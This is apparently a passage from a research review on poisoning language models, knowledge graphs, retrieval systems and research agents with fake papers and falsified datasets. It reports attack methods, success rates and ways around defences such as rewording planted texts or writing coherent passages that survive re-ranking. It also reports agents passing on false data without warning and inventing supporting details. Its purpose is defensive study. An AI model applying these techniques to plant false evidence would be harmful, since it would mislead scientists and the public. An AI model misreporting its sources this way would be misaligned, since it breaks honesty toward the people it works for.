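When a model knows little about a subject, a false claim about it is easier to teach in one respect, because there is little true knowledge to overcome. But the model still has to learn the claim from a few documents, as it would a true one. If it learns hardly anything from 20 genuine papers, it probably won't learn much from ten fakes.

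Suppose a model learns a claim only after seeing 100 documents that agree on it, and then follows the majority. Fifty fakes would have no effect, whatever the size of the topic. Two hundred fakes would make the model accept the false claim on a topic with 20 genuine papers, but not on one with 20,000. These invented numbers show how the hypothesis could be true for large batches of fakes but not for small ones.

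Paper mills may also produce claims that a model would have guessed anyway. Many of the problem papers that Park and colleagues found report how reducing a gene's activity affects cancer cells. If most such papers report slower growth, a model that knows nothing about GPR137 might still guess that reducing its activity slows growth. A baseline measurement is needed to detect such guesses.

Experiments on model memory also suggest that obscure false claims may not last long. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) added invented passages to the fine-tuning data of a Google model with 8 billion parameters. Passages that contradicted common knowledge remained in the model's memory after 10,000 further training steps. Versions that used the same keywords sensibly faded much faster, as did versions with the words in random order.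 Surprising but coherent passages may have lasted longer because they cause larger adjustments to the model.

A made-up finding about an obscure gene contradicts little in the model's earlier training data, so the model may forget it, as it did the sensible passages. The study used only five contradictory facts, though, and they stopped appearing in the training data at some point. A published fake can stay in the literature for years and enter the training data of each new model.

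Sun and colleagues found that a model could retain part of a passage for 10,000 training steps after as few as ten presentations, while Souly and colleagues needed more than 100 documents to create a backdoor. Sun's team mostly trained on two examples at a time, so each planted passage made up half of a training step. In the original training of a large model, each step includes far more text, so a single document is a much smaller share of it. The minimum number of documents therefore depends on when and how they appear in training, and 250 is not a general threshold.

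### False answers, later decisions and corrections

Most of these experiments judge a model by its answers, but scientists also use models for tasks that depend on a fact without asking about it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, tested how far a false fact spreads. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country about the capitals of certain countries, and trained matching models on the true capitals for comparison. On direct tests, the poisoned models favoured the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time.

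Each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among a group of four cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The poisoned models' answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the matching models' answers did. They also led to other wrong cities more often, and overall accuracy was 3.3 to 26.4 points lower. A direct question could therefore overestimate how often a false finding about a gene affects a later task, such as ranking drug targets. It could also miss errors that don't look like the planted claim.

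In another test, the pair used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which included the claim that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with one in 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the posts' figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight. In tests with fake papers, searching only for a paper's exact result could undercount affected answers in the same way.

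Further training corrected the false capitals only if it covered the affected countries. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training one model on text that left those countries out, the number of answers starting with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Clean text did weaken the language-switching backdoor, but correcting a false fact may require text that states the true one. Well-studied topics get a steady supply of such text, but a narrow topic may get none for years, so errors there could last longer even if they are no easier to introduce.

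Training on the true capitals corrected the model's direct answers but not always its choices in the game. In one experiment, the false statements had replaced the true ones in the earlier training. After correction, the model favoured the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but chose the right city in only 10.8% of games, no better than guessing. A model given the same correction without the earlier poisoning chose correctly 88.4% of the time. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, and the corrected model then chose the right city 82.7% of the time. Fake papers usually add to the genuine literature instead of replacing it, so this second result is probably the better guide to their effect.

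### Getting into the training data

In all these experiments, the researchers put the false text directly into the training set. A real attacker would first have to get it past the programs that collect and filter web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that comments on public websites would get through. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of passing each stage. To avoid posting falsehoods on real sites, they inserted comments into saved copies of web pages.

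| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the language and quality filters | 5.5% |
| All three stages | 0.13% |

At that rate, someone would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Online advertisements would almost never get in, because the program that collects the pages doesn't save their text.

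The 0.13% estimate applies to comments on random web pages, not to research papers. The Pile included large collections of PubMed articles and abstracts, and a fake paper in one of them would have skipped most of these stages. Its chance of inclusion was probably far higher, although HALFLIFE did not measure it. Developers who choose their scientific sources carefully may still include fake papers that a mill has managed to publish.

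Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. A false claim in ordinary prose is harder to filter out than a backdoor because the writing looks normal.

Even if a claim gets into the training data, later training may suppress it. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one company over a rival. In the largest model, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised the model's preference for that company by 11.2 percentage points. After further training on chat and safety examples, only 2.3 points of the increase remained, and only 2.6 points remained when 0.1% of the tokens had been poisoned.

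An earlier experiment by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found longer-lasting effects. They planted false comparisons in 0.1% of the training data, without a trigger. The effect persisted after instruction and safety training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the largest model stated that California is bigger than Texas. Their instruction and safety training differed from that of the later experiment, which could explain why the effect lasted longer. They also used about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, roughly as much as 10,000 research papers, which is far more fakes than any narrow topic has.

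Larger models do not seem to be safer in general. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from poisoned fine-tuning data. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, however, larger models kept less of the planted preference after chat training. A larger model may learn more easily both from a few fakes and from the training meant to correct it.

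Graf and colleagues also suggest that attackers may find it easier to saturate languages with little text online. The reasoning is the same as for narrow scientific topics, but they did not test it.

### Number, share and the missing experiment

The experiments make the most sense if the number of false documents and their share of the documents on a subject affect different steps. A model needs a minimum number of documents to learn a claim, and the backdoor results suggest that this minimum barely grows with the size of the training collection. Once the model has seen enough, the balance between true and false documents on the subject probably decides which answer it gives. Many poisoning studies report the share of the whole training collection, which predicts neither step well. In the backdoor experiment, that share varied more than twentyfold with no clear effect on the result.

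On this account, a narrow topic is easier to corrupt only if it has enough fake papers for a model to learn from them. None of the experiments described here tests this directly, because none keeps the number of false documents fixed while varying the number of genuine ones about the same claim.

Such an experiment could use invented facts, so that the researchers would control all the evidence for and against each claim. They might mix 50, 250 or 1,000 false documents with between zero and 20,000 genuine ones, adding unrelated text to keep the total fixed. They would also need to ask the model the same questions before and after instruction training, because a difference that disappeared at that stage would matter little to chatbot users.

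## Experiments that put false papers into search indexes and knowledge graphs

Researchers can add papers to a search index or knowledge graph, or delete them, without training a new language model, so these experiments are easier than those on training data. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes Scorpius, a program that writes a fake abstract to make a chosen drug look relevant to a chosen disease. The team added one fake abstract at a time to 3,818,528 real ones, rebuilt the knowledge graph, and measured how far the drug moved up the list of candidate treatments. They compared the results for rare and common drugs.

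### How one abstract changes a ranking

To build the graph, software tagged the names of drugs, diseases and genes in every sentence. When a sentence contained two of these names, another program analysed its grammar to find the shortest chain of words connecting them. A lookup table matched that chain to a type of relation, such as a drug treating a disease. If different sentences gave different relations for the same pair, the graph used the most common one. The finished graph contained 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes.

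This procedure gives a single paper a lot of influence over a drug and disease pair that no other paper mentions. The graph records the same link whether one abstract supports it or five hundred do. The vote between relations protects against a fake paper only when genuine papers already mention the pair.

To rank the drugs, a model learns a list of numbers for every drug, disease and relation. In DistMult, one of the three models tested, a drug's score for a disease is Σ dᵢrᵢsᵢ, where d, r and s are the lists for the drug, the treatment relation and the disease. Training adjusts the numbers so that links in the graph score higher than made-up ones, and the program then sorts the drugs by score. If a drug has only a few links, those links determine its numbers, so one false link can change the numbers a lot.

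Yang and colleagues began by inserting false links directly. They paired each of the 80 drugs that medical abstracts mention most often with five random diseases. Adding one false link raised the share of drugs that ranked first for their disease from 0.3% to 48.2%, and the share that ranked in the top ten from 1.9% to 64.3%.

A real attacker can't edit the graph, so they would have to create the link by publishing text. The team took 2,000 unlinked drug–disease pairs and substituted each pair's names for the original names in a real abstract. The extraction software linked at least 30% of the pairs. Scorpius does better by choosing a link that would raise the drug's rank and still look plausible, then using language models to write an abstract containing it. The link may connect the drug to something near the disease in the graph instead of to the disease itself.

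One abstract from Scorpius moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. This figure presumably covers only pairs that started in the top 1,000, since inserting a link directly brought 64.3% of all drugs into the top ten.

The drugs were some of the best known in medicine, but the team chose the diseases at random. Few papers are likely to discuss a given drug as a treatment for a random disease, so each test probably involved a narrow topic within a large literature.

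### Rare drugs, new drugs and larger graphs

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues ranked all the drugs by how often abstracts mention them and compared groups from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking. Rare drugs were more vulnerable to a fake abstract. The main text doesn't report the size of this difference, so the result supports the hypothesis but doesn't show how much rarity matters. Rare drugs may also differ from common ones in other ways, such as the kinds of disease they treat.

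The test on new drugs avoids that problem. The team deleted all of a drug's genuine links, so that it looked newly discovered, and compared the effect of poisoning with and without those links, so only the genuine evidence differed. Drugs without genuine links were more vulnerable. This is close to the experiment that nobody has yet done with training data, although it compares only having all of the genuine links with having none.

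The result may not carry over to systems that read whole papers. A paper can report that a drug failed, and a reader can weigh that against a fake success. Most links in this kind of graph record a connection between two things, so genuine papers protect a drug mainly by linking it to other diseases and genes, which makes its numbers harder to shift even if none of the papers contradicts the fake.

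Larger graphs were more resistant to poisoning. The team compared graphs of 20,000 to 60,000 items, then added data from another source to reach 120,000 items of ten types. For a fair comparison, it chose drugs with the same starting rank in each graph. Poisoning still worked in the largest graph when filtering was light. These tests changed the size of the whole graph, not the amount of evidence about one drug.

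A graph built from a year of bioRxiv preprints was more vulnerable than one built from peer-reviewed papers, even though the team had trimmed the peer-reviewed graph to the same number of items. The team attributes the difference to the higher quality of reviewed papers. Another possible explanation is that the peer-reviewed graph drew on a much larger literature and had more links per item, so the preprint graph was more vulnerable because it was sparse. That would also fit the hypothesis.

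Making a drug look important for every disease at once was much harder than promoting it for one, so a single fake abstract is most effective when it supports a specific claim. Adding two or three links raised a drug further than adding one, and the gain levelled off after ten.

### Filtering the graph, and how the result has aged

The team also tried removing suspicious links before ranking the drugs. The false papers still had a substantial effect after light or medium filtering, but strict filtering greatly reduced it. The strict filter also removed many real links and made the rankings worse. It would probably harm rare drugs most, because a true discovery about a rare drug can have as little support in the graph as a false one.

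When the team asked GPT-4 to identify and reject harmful papers from their abstracts, 78.2% of the fakes passed even a strict version of the check. Human evaluators also found it hard to tell the fake abstracts from ones that people had written.

Scorpius used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and today's models would write more convincing fakes. They might also be better than GPT-4 at spotting implausible claims, so the 78.2% figure is out of date. The main weakness has probably changed less, because it comes from letting a single sentence create a link in the graph. Yang and colleagues also tested three newer extraction programs besides the one they used to build the graph, and swapping names into real abstracts worked against all four.

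The graph could record how many independent papers support each link, and the ranking program could give less weight to links with only one source. That would weaken the attack, but it would also lower the ranking of true findings that nobody has replicated, which are common on narrow topics.

### Why PoisonedRAG worked so well

Most assistants used by scientists search for passages of text instead of links in a graph. The best-known attack on such systems is *PoisonedRAG*, which planted five texts per question and nearly always produced the false answer. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TRIS* that each text had two parts. One matched the question, in the simplest version by repeating it, so that the search would rank the text highly. The other stated the false answer in the confident style of an encyclopedia.

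The attack depended on conditions a paper mill would rarely have. The attacker knew the exact question in advance and wrote all five texts to support the same wrong answer. The system also searched for whole texts, ranked them once, and passed the results to a language model without checking them.

Five planted texts can produce a false answer even when the model also receives many other documents. Bin Munir and colleagues repeated the attack on a system that retrieved 50 documents for each question and used GPT-3.5 to answer. It succeeded on 67%, 87% and 64% of questions in three standard question sets. In the first set, a planted text ranked first for every question, but one planted text alone never produced the false answer, while five did so about two-thirds of the time.

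### Splitting documents and ranking them twice

Real systems usually split documents into short passages and rank the best matches a second time. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested *PoisonedRAG* texts on such a system with six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The attack succeeded 12% to 17% of the time, whereas it had succeeded 84% to 93% of the time on a simple system.

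Splitting a text can separate the part that matches the question from the part that gives the false answer. When Nie and colleagues cut the texts into pieces of 128 characters, the best piece of a typical text matched the question only about a third as well as the whole text had. The second ranking also made the attack harder because it places passages higher when they make sense alone and answer the question directly.

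The team then designed a new attack for these conditions. Each passage makes sense by itself and contains both the topic and the false answer. The attack succeeded 89% to 96% of the time. When the team stopped optimising for coherent writing, the success rate with GPT-4o on one question set fell from 92% to 43%.

An ordinary fake paper already has many of these properties. Its abstract names the gene, describes an experiment and states a result, usually in a few sentences that a system would keep together. OpenScholar's 250-word passages are long enough to hold those sentences, and each includes the paper's title. So although splitting texts into passages and ranking them a second time defeats crude planted texts, it probably offers little protection against a well-written fake paper on the right topic.

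### How much the attacker knows, and how far the fakes spread

Sung and colleagues also measured how genuine documents are affected when fakes reach the top ten. The table shows the results for 300 questions about scientific claims. The search combined keyword matching with a simple form of search by meaning, and each fake repeated its target question in full.

| Fakes in the collection | Questions with a fake in the top ten | Questions with a relevant genuine document in the top ten |
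|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 66.3% |
| One for the question asked | 100% | 64.7% |
| Three for the question asked | 100% | 59.3% |
| Five for the question asked | 100% | 54.7% |
| Five for each of the 300 questions | 100% | 41.0% |

A single fake reached the top ten every time, and adding more mainly pushed out genuine documents. The damage grew when every question had its own fakes, because fakes written for one question also appeared in the results for others. Similarly, if a narrow topic were flooded with twenty fake papers about different effects of the same gene, they could compete with the genuine papers on almost any question about that gene.

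The attacker's knowledge matters less when questions are short. In another collection, which had 3,633 documents, the questions averaged about 2.5 informative words, roughly as many as a scientist's question about GPR137 and cancer would contain. Fakes that included two of a question's informative words reached the top ten for 84.8% of these questions, compared with 39.5% of the longer scientific questions. In more than half of the short questions, those two words were the only informative ones.

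Sung and colleagues also tried rejecting documents that shared too many words with the question. This separates fake papers from genuine ones poorly, since both use the words of their topic. A strict limit kept most of the fakes containing four of the question's words out of the top ten. But on the scientific questions, it also cut a standard quality score for ordinary searches from 0.465 to 0.082. A method that favours variety in the results did not reduce the number of questions with a fake in the top ten.

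The experiment measured only the search results, not how many wrong answers a language model would have given from them. A good model might ignore a document that only repeats the question, but it would still have less genuine evidence to work with.

### Filters that look for tampering

Some defences look for signs that someone has altered a document to make it easier to find. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) tests two of them. RAGPart splits each document into fragments, converts each fragment into numbers, and averages the numbers over different combinations of fragments. It searches with each combination and keeps the documents that appear most often. RAGMask hides a few words of a document at a time. If the document's match with the question drops sharply, RAGMask ignores those words and ranks the document again.

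The team tested two defences, RAGPart and RAGMask, by adding text to irrelevant documents to make the search return them. Without a defence, this worked for 10% to 95% of questions, depending on the attack and the search model. RAGPart reduced the figure to 14% or less, and RAGMask to 9% or less. But the defences also made the search miss genuine documents. With RAGPart, the share of questions for which the search found at least one relevant document fell by 16 to 37 percentage points. The drop was smaller with RAGMask. Such losses matter more on a narrow topic, where there may be no other paper to find.

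Neither method can stop a false document that is relevant to the search. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that puts Mount Everest in Spain. A search for Everest's location should return it, and the error can only be caught in a later step. Likewise, a search for GPR137 should return a fake paper about GPR137.

Suppose RAGPart divides a document into five fragments, which gives ten combinations of three. If an attacker alters two fragments, and a combination misleads the search only when it contains both, then only three of the ten combinations mislead it and the genuine documents win the vote. In a paper that is fake throughout, every fragment supports the false claim, so every combination does too.

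The protection also weakens as the number of altered documents grows. In the team's analysis, the guarantee holds for n altered documents only if less than 1/(n+1) of the combinations are misleading. If three combinations out of ten are misleading, it holds for one or two altered documents, where the limits are a half and a third, but not for three, where the limit is a quarter.

### Filters that compare documents

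The defence in *TRIS* combines three filters. The first converts the retrieved documents into numbers with a second model, groups them by similarity, and keeps the largest group. The second removes any document whose opening repeats the question. The third, which is optional, has a language model answer the question from memory and removes documents that clearly contradict that answer. Using only the first two filters, Bin Munir and colleagues cut the success rate of the *PoisonedRAG* attack from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14%, and from 64% to 4%.

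Most of the improvement came from removing documents that repeat the question. On one question set, that filter alone reduced the attack's success rate to 4%, while keeping the largest group reduced it only to 33%. Rewording the repeated question easily got past the filter and raised the success rate to 32% on the same set. Adding the check against the model's memory lowered it to 15%. Papers from a paper mill don't open by repeating a user's question, so the 32% and 15% results are more relevant to them than the 3% result.

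The memory check relies on what the model learned in training. Bin Munir and colleagues tested it on ten questions about events after the model's training ended. The check made no judgement on any of them and removed no documents. That is better than removing true papers at random, but the check would probably not remove fake papers about an obscure gene either. The other two filters still removed all 30 planted documents in this test.

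*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar combination. It looks for suspiciously similar documents and compares the structure of each document's claims with that of verified examples. It removes a document only if both tests flag it. Before answering, a language model checks whether each remaining document fits the question, the other documents and what the model learned in training.

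With GPT-4o and no defence, heavy poisoning produced the false answer for 81.8% of questions in one set, and only 11.9% of answers were correct. SeCon-RAG cut the attack's success rate to 2.4% and raised accuracy to 83.6%. Its final check seems to matter most. With a smaller model, removing that check raised the attack's success rate on the same questions from 8% to 56%, while removing the earlier filters raised it only to 25%. The exact sizes of these increases are doubtful, because the reported accuracy and attack success rate without the final check add up to more than 100%.

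These results may not carry over to narrow scientific topics. The questions came from general collections, and GPT-4o probably knew many of the answers already. The system also needed ten verified documents for each collection, and someone would have to choose them. The search for suspiciously similar documents might catch papers from the same paper mill, but it could also flag genuine papers about the same gene, because they are similar too.

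Attackers can adapt to these defences too. A new attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded 65% to 79% of the time against SeCon-RAG, and 65% to 86% of the time across four defences that included it. These attacks still targeted known questions, and the experiments used language models that are now old. The attacks might succeed less often against newer models, especially on subjects that their training data covers well.

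### When most of the papers are fake

A defence that trusts agreement among documents works only if most of the relevant documents are genuine. This applies to keeping the largest group of similar documents and to RobustRAG, an earlier method that answers the question separately from each document and combines the answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues object that this approach requires many good documents, each able to answer the question alone. Si and colleagues report that majority voting often fails when poisoning is heavy.

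Whether a small topic is at a disadvantage depends on how many documents the system reads. Suppose it reads k documents and follows the majority, and that every fake ranks above every genuine paper. If the topic has g genuine papers, the fakes win once their number exceeds g or k/2, whichever is smaller. The table gives the number of fakes needed.

| Documents read | Fakes needed with 20 genuine papers | Fakes needed with 20,000 genuine papers |
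|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 50 | 21 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 501 |

When fakes rank this well, a large topic is safer than a narrow one only if the system reads far down the search results. Current systems that pass ten or so passages to a model would be about equally exposed on both.

Bin Munir and colleagues have some evidence about the majority problem. They kept five fakes for each question and varied the number of documents retrieved. With five documents, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time despite the first two filters, compared with 3% to 4% with ten or more. The team explains that grouping works badly with so few documents. The fakes could also have filled all five places, leaving no genuine document to keep.

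They then increased the number of fakes to as many as 20 per question, and the attack's success stayed at 4%. The team concludes that adding more fakes can't overwhelm this defence the way it could overwhelm a simple vote. But the test used only 25 questions. If the system still retrieved 50 documents, as in the main experiment, even 20 fakes were a minority. The fakes also seem to have been the original kind, which repeat the question and are easy to remove. A harder test would use reworded fakes and let them outnumber the genuine documents.

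Some real topics may already lack a majority of honest papers. The gene GPR137 may be one, since seven of the eleven papers that Park and colleagues checked had wrong sequences. If those seven agree, a filter that keeps the majority view would favour them over the other four. Retrieving more documents would not help, because they would be about other genes.

Reading more documents helped in the *TRIS* experiment because it brought in material that was not fake. This roughly varies the amount of genuine evidence while keeping the fakes fixed, but many of the extra documents may have been irrelevant to the answer. None of the document-search experiments described here varies only the number of genuine papers on a question. The new-drug test with Scorpius comes closest, but it uses a knowledge graph and has no intermediate levels.

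Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could choose questions with many genuine papers, add the same ten fakes to each, and then delete genuine papers in stages until only a few were left. They could replace the deleted papers with unrelated ones to keep the collection the same size. At each stage, they could record how many fakes the search returned and how often the answer was wrong, with and without a defence. They would also need to run each stage without the fakes as a baseline.

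## Experiments with AI research agents given falsified data

A research agent is an AI system that plans its own searches, downloads data, writes and runs analysis code, and drafts a report. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether a stranger could steer such an agent by leaving one false dataset where it might look. In about half of 450 runs, the agent's report included the false data without any warning.

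### The attack and the test

Gyevnár and colleagues describe an attack they call indirect data poisoning, which they say nobody has yet observed in practice. An attacker downloads a genuine dataset, alters it to support a false claim, and uploads the copy to a public data platform. An honest scientist later asks an agent to research the topic. If the agent finds the copy and trusts it, the scientist may publish the false result as an independent finding. The attacker has no access to the agent or the scientist's request, and needs no fake paper or hidden instructions.

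The team chose five topics and made two false versions of a dataset for each, supporting opposite claims.

| Topic | What the genuine data suggested | The two false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring discrimination | The gap in callbacks between majority and minority applicants had barely changed | The gap has grown, or shrunk, since 2021 |
| Immigration and fertility in Europe | The two are not strongly related | Rising, or falling, immigration drives the fall in fertility |
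| Generative AI and motivation | Using AI on one task lowers motivation on the next, unaided one | AI use raises, or sharply lowers, later motivation |
| Police stops in Philadelphia | The rate of stops of Black drivers had stayed about the same | The rate has fallen, or risen, since 2018 |
| Self-driving car safety in California | Self-driving cars have fewer accidents, going by raw counts | They are more, or less, likely to have serious accidents |

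The methods took little effort. For hiring, the team added invented studies dated after 2021, when the genuine data ended. For policing, it added false records up to 2024 to a dataset that stopped in mid-2018. It also wrote a description of each dataset that argued for the false claim.

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Code (running the model Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each agent received three prompts per topic: one neutral sentence, a more detailed request, and a long request for a critical analysis. Different team members wrote the prompts and altered the data, and no prompt mentioned a dataset. The team ran every combination of three agents, five topics, two false claims and three prompts five times, for a total of 450 runs.

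The team stored the false data in private repositories on four data platforms to keep it off the open web. The agents searched those platforms through a tool that listed the private datasets alongside public ones and made them look public. The team told the agents to try this tool before searching more widely, which could have made them rely on datasets more than usual. In spot checks without that instruction, the agents still looked for datasets and downloaded them.

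A language model scored the reports, and its scores agreed closely with one author's on a sample of 45. A run counted as a full success for the attacker if false statistics or a false conclusion reached the report and the agent expressed no caveat or suspicion.

### What the agents did with the false data

The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84.2% of runs. The attack succeeded fully in 49.6%, and in another 9.8% the false results appeared with a caveat or some suspicion. It made no measurable difference which of the two opposite claims the data supported.

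The agents noticed something wrong in only 27 of 450 runs (6.0%). They blamed an honest error in the methods or reporting in 23 of those runs and recognised deliberate manipulation in the other four.

| Agent | Attack fully succeeded | Agent noticed a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex | 31.3% | 11.3% |

All three companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

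Asking for a critical analysis reduced the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61.3% with the neutral prompt to 26.7%. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of this drop to retrieval, since the agents downloaded the false dataset in 90.7% of runs with the neutral prompt and 76.7% with the critical one. The agents did not get better at spotting false data, as detection stayed in single figures.

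Most of the improvement with the critical prompt came after the download, when agents set the false dataset aside. Of the runs that downloaded it, about 68% reached a false conclusion with the neutral prompt and about 35% with the critical one. If the rate had been 68% with both prompts, the critical prompt would still have produced false conclusions in 52% of runs. Agents occasionally set the dataset aside because it lacked peer review, but more often because it didn't suit the methods the prompt asked for, such as causal analysis. This protection is partly luck, because agents would have kept a false dataset that suited those methods.

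Some agents missed the false dataset because they searched for a single broad word, such as "fertility", and it was lost among the many results. Others missed it because their search terms were too specific. On a narrow topic, even a broad search would return only a few datasets, so agents would be less likely to miss a false one by searching too broadly.

Finding the genuine data did not always lead agents to reject the false data. The false description of the motivation dataset criticised the original's methods, and agents sometimes repeated such criticism while accepting the fake. One agent falsely reported that the researchers had registered their study plan in advance, and another that a peer-reviewed paper citing the genuine dataset also cited the false one. Agents often explained surprising results by mixing real literature with the false description, which would make the error hard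 for a reader to trace.

### A young question and an older one

The attack succeeded fully in 68.9% of runs on generative AI and motivation, but in only 35.6% of runs on self-driving cars. Each topic had exactly one false dataset, so this comparison is the closest the study comes to testing the hypothesis.

Research on AI and motivation is recent, and its findings conflict. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the agents had weak expectations about the answer, especially when the prompts used theoretical terms such as "motivational decay". An agent with weak expectations has little reason to doubt a false result, which fits what Metales and colleagues found with claims about invented people.

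But the prompts could explain much of the gap. Two of the three prompts about self-driving cars included an instruction to examine how different reporting rules distort the comparison with human drivers. The prompts about fertility, the other of the two topics hardest to poison, also encouraged scepticism. Comparing the topics on their neutral prompts alone would remove this problem but leave only 30 runs per topic.

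Download rates also differed between topics, which explains part of the gap. The platforms might explain some of it too, since the motivation data and the self-driving data were on different ones. To check this, the team adjusted for the proportion of genuine datasets among those each run downloaded, and the differences between topics hardly changed. That proportion roughly measures how contaminated the agent's data was, so if the hypothesis were right, the adjustment should have made a bigger difference. This is mild evidence against the hypothesis, although the measure leaves out the papers an agent read and its prior knowledge.

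A large existing literature did not appear to protect a topic from poisoning. Researchers have studied racial disparities in police stops heavily, yet that topic was easier to poison than either self-driving cars or fertility. The overall totals imply that the attack succeeded in roughly half of the runs on policing and hiring combined.

Gyevnár and colleagues explain that the agents probably knew that disparities exist but not whether they were growing or shrinking. The false records also covered years missing from the genuine dataset. An agent could therefore have a large literature on police stops but little to contradict a claim about Philadelphia in 2022. If so, the policing question was a narrow topic after all, which would support the hypothesis. But this explanation came after the result was known, and with five topics, a different result would have been just as easy to explain.

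The team neither chose the topics by size nor counted the genuine papers on each. All five are social questions on which experts disagree, and all the data came in tables. The authors expect that agents may have firmer knowledge in medicine and the natural sciences, but that good fakes there could also be harder to spot. On a little-studied gene, an agent would have little knowledge to draw on, and fakes could be hard to spot because the subject is technical.

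### Instructions that made agents check

In another 450 runs, the team tested two defences that any scientist could add to an agent's instructions. The first was a persona describing an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The second combined that persona with a data provenance audit, in which the agent ran five checks on each dataset and gave it a risk score.

| Outcome | Neutral prompt | Persona | Persona and audit |
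|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the false data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False results reached the report, with or without a caveat | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent noticed a problem | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

With the persona, the attack still succeeded fully in 16.7% of runs. The agents used the false data almost as often as before, but were more careful about what they concluded from it. The audit cut full success to zero, mostly by stopping agents from using the data, though they still used it in 40% of runs. In 8.7% of runs, some false results reached the report with a caveat attached. A later AI system that extracts findings from such a report could easily lose the caveat.

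The three agents tended to miss the problem in different runs. If a scientist had used all three and heeded a warning from any of them, detection would have risen to 72% with the persona and 96% with the audit. More warnings would also mean more false alarms. The audit rejected a genuine dataset in three runs, each time because of real oddities in the data.

These are good results for a few paragraphs of instructions. But nobody had designed the false datasets to pass the audit, and Gyevnár and colleagues accept that a more determined attacker might require stronger measures.

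### Which checks would work on a narrow topic

The team also measured how strongly the score on each check predicted a final verdict of high risk. It reported this as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of that verdict rise with each step in the score. The last column of the table is an inference about narrow topics, which the study didn't test.

| Check | Odds ratio | Likely value on a narrow topic |
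|---|---|---|
| Compare with related datasets | 648 | Low: there may be none, or only other fakes |
| Look for statistical anomalies | 145 | Unchanged: it needs only the dataset itself |
| Find credible papers that use the dataset | 33 | Low: genuine datasets may have none either |
| Look at downloads, stars and other signs of popularity | 30 | Low: genuine datasets may be unpopular too |
| Consider deliberate manipulation | Not a leading predictor | Unchanged: it prompts suspicion but adds no evidence |

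The odds ratios show which scores the agents relied on, not which checks were most accurate. Ratios in the hundreds suggest that the scores predicted the verdicts almost perfectly, in which case the exact size of the ratios means little. Removing one check at a time would have better shown which checks mattered most for accuracy.

Still, a narrow topic may not allow the check that mattered most to the agents. Popularity is weak evidence on any topic, because three of the four platforms count downloads by the dataset's own uploader. A genuine dataset on an obscure gene, with no citations, few downloads and nothing to compare it with, could look as suspicious as a fake. The audit's low rate of false alarms may therefore not hold on such topics, and rejecting the only genuine dataset would leave the scientist with no genuine data.

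The remaining clues are statistical anomalies. The agents caught impossible values and suspiciously even distributions, but a careful forger would avoid these. Agents can also miss crude signs when nobody tells them to look. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review a manuscript with fabricated data in which every result ended in the same digit. Out of 16 combinations of model and agent software, only Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 noticed. The same model missed the pattern in two other agent programs, although one of those reviews listed many smaller flaws. This was a single task, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

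Other false data contain no anomaly to find. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) secretly changed the results that data-analysis agents received from their software, but left the source tables intact. In one example, the highest revenue figure was correct but appeared next to the wrong shop's name, so checking whether the number was plausible would not catch the error. In 118 tasks with a GPT model, such changes cut the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent software.

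Repeating the task helped when only the first result was false, because the second attempt could reach the true data. When later results could also be false, agents often checked and still adopted the wrong answer. Comparing datasets has the same weakness on a flooded topic. If a paper mill produced both datasets on a gene, comparing them would make the fake data look more credible.

Gyevnár and colleagues propose that trusted third parties certify datasets as real. Certification would work equally well on a topic of any size, but someone would have to certify the obscure datasets too.

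### One false document or several

The study used one false dataset per topic, so it can't show whether several would do more harm. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of false documents. They tested deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports but don't usually analyse raw data. For each of 100 research tasks, the team wrote documents supporting one false conclusion and added them to the material the agent could find. They counted only reports in which the agent endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

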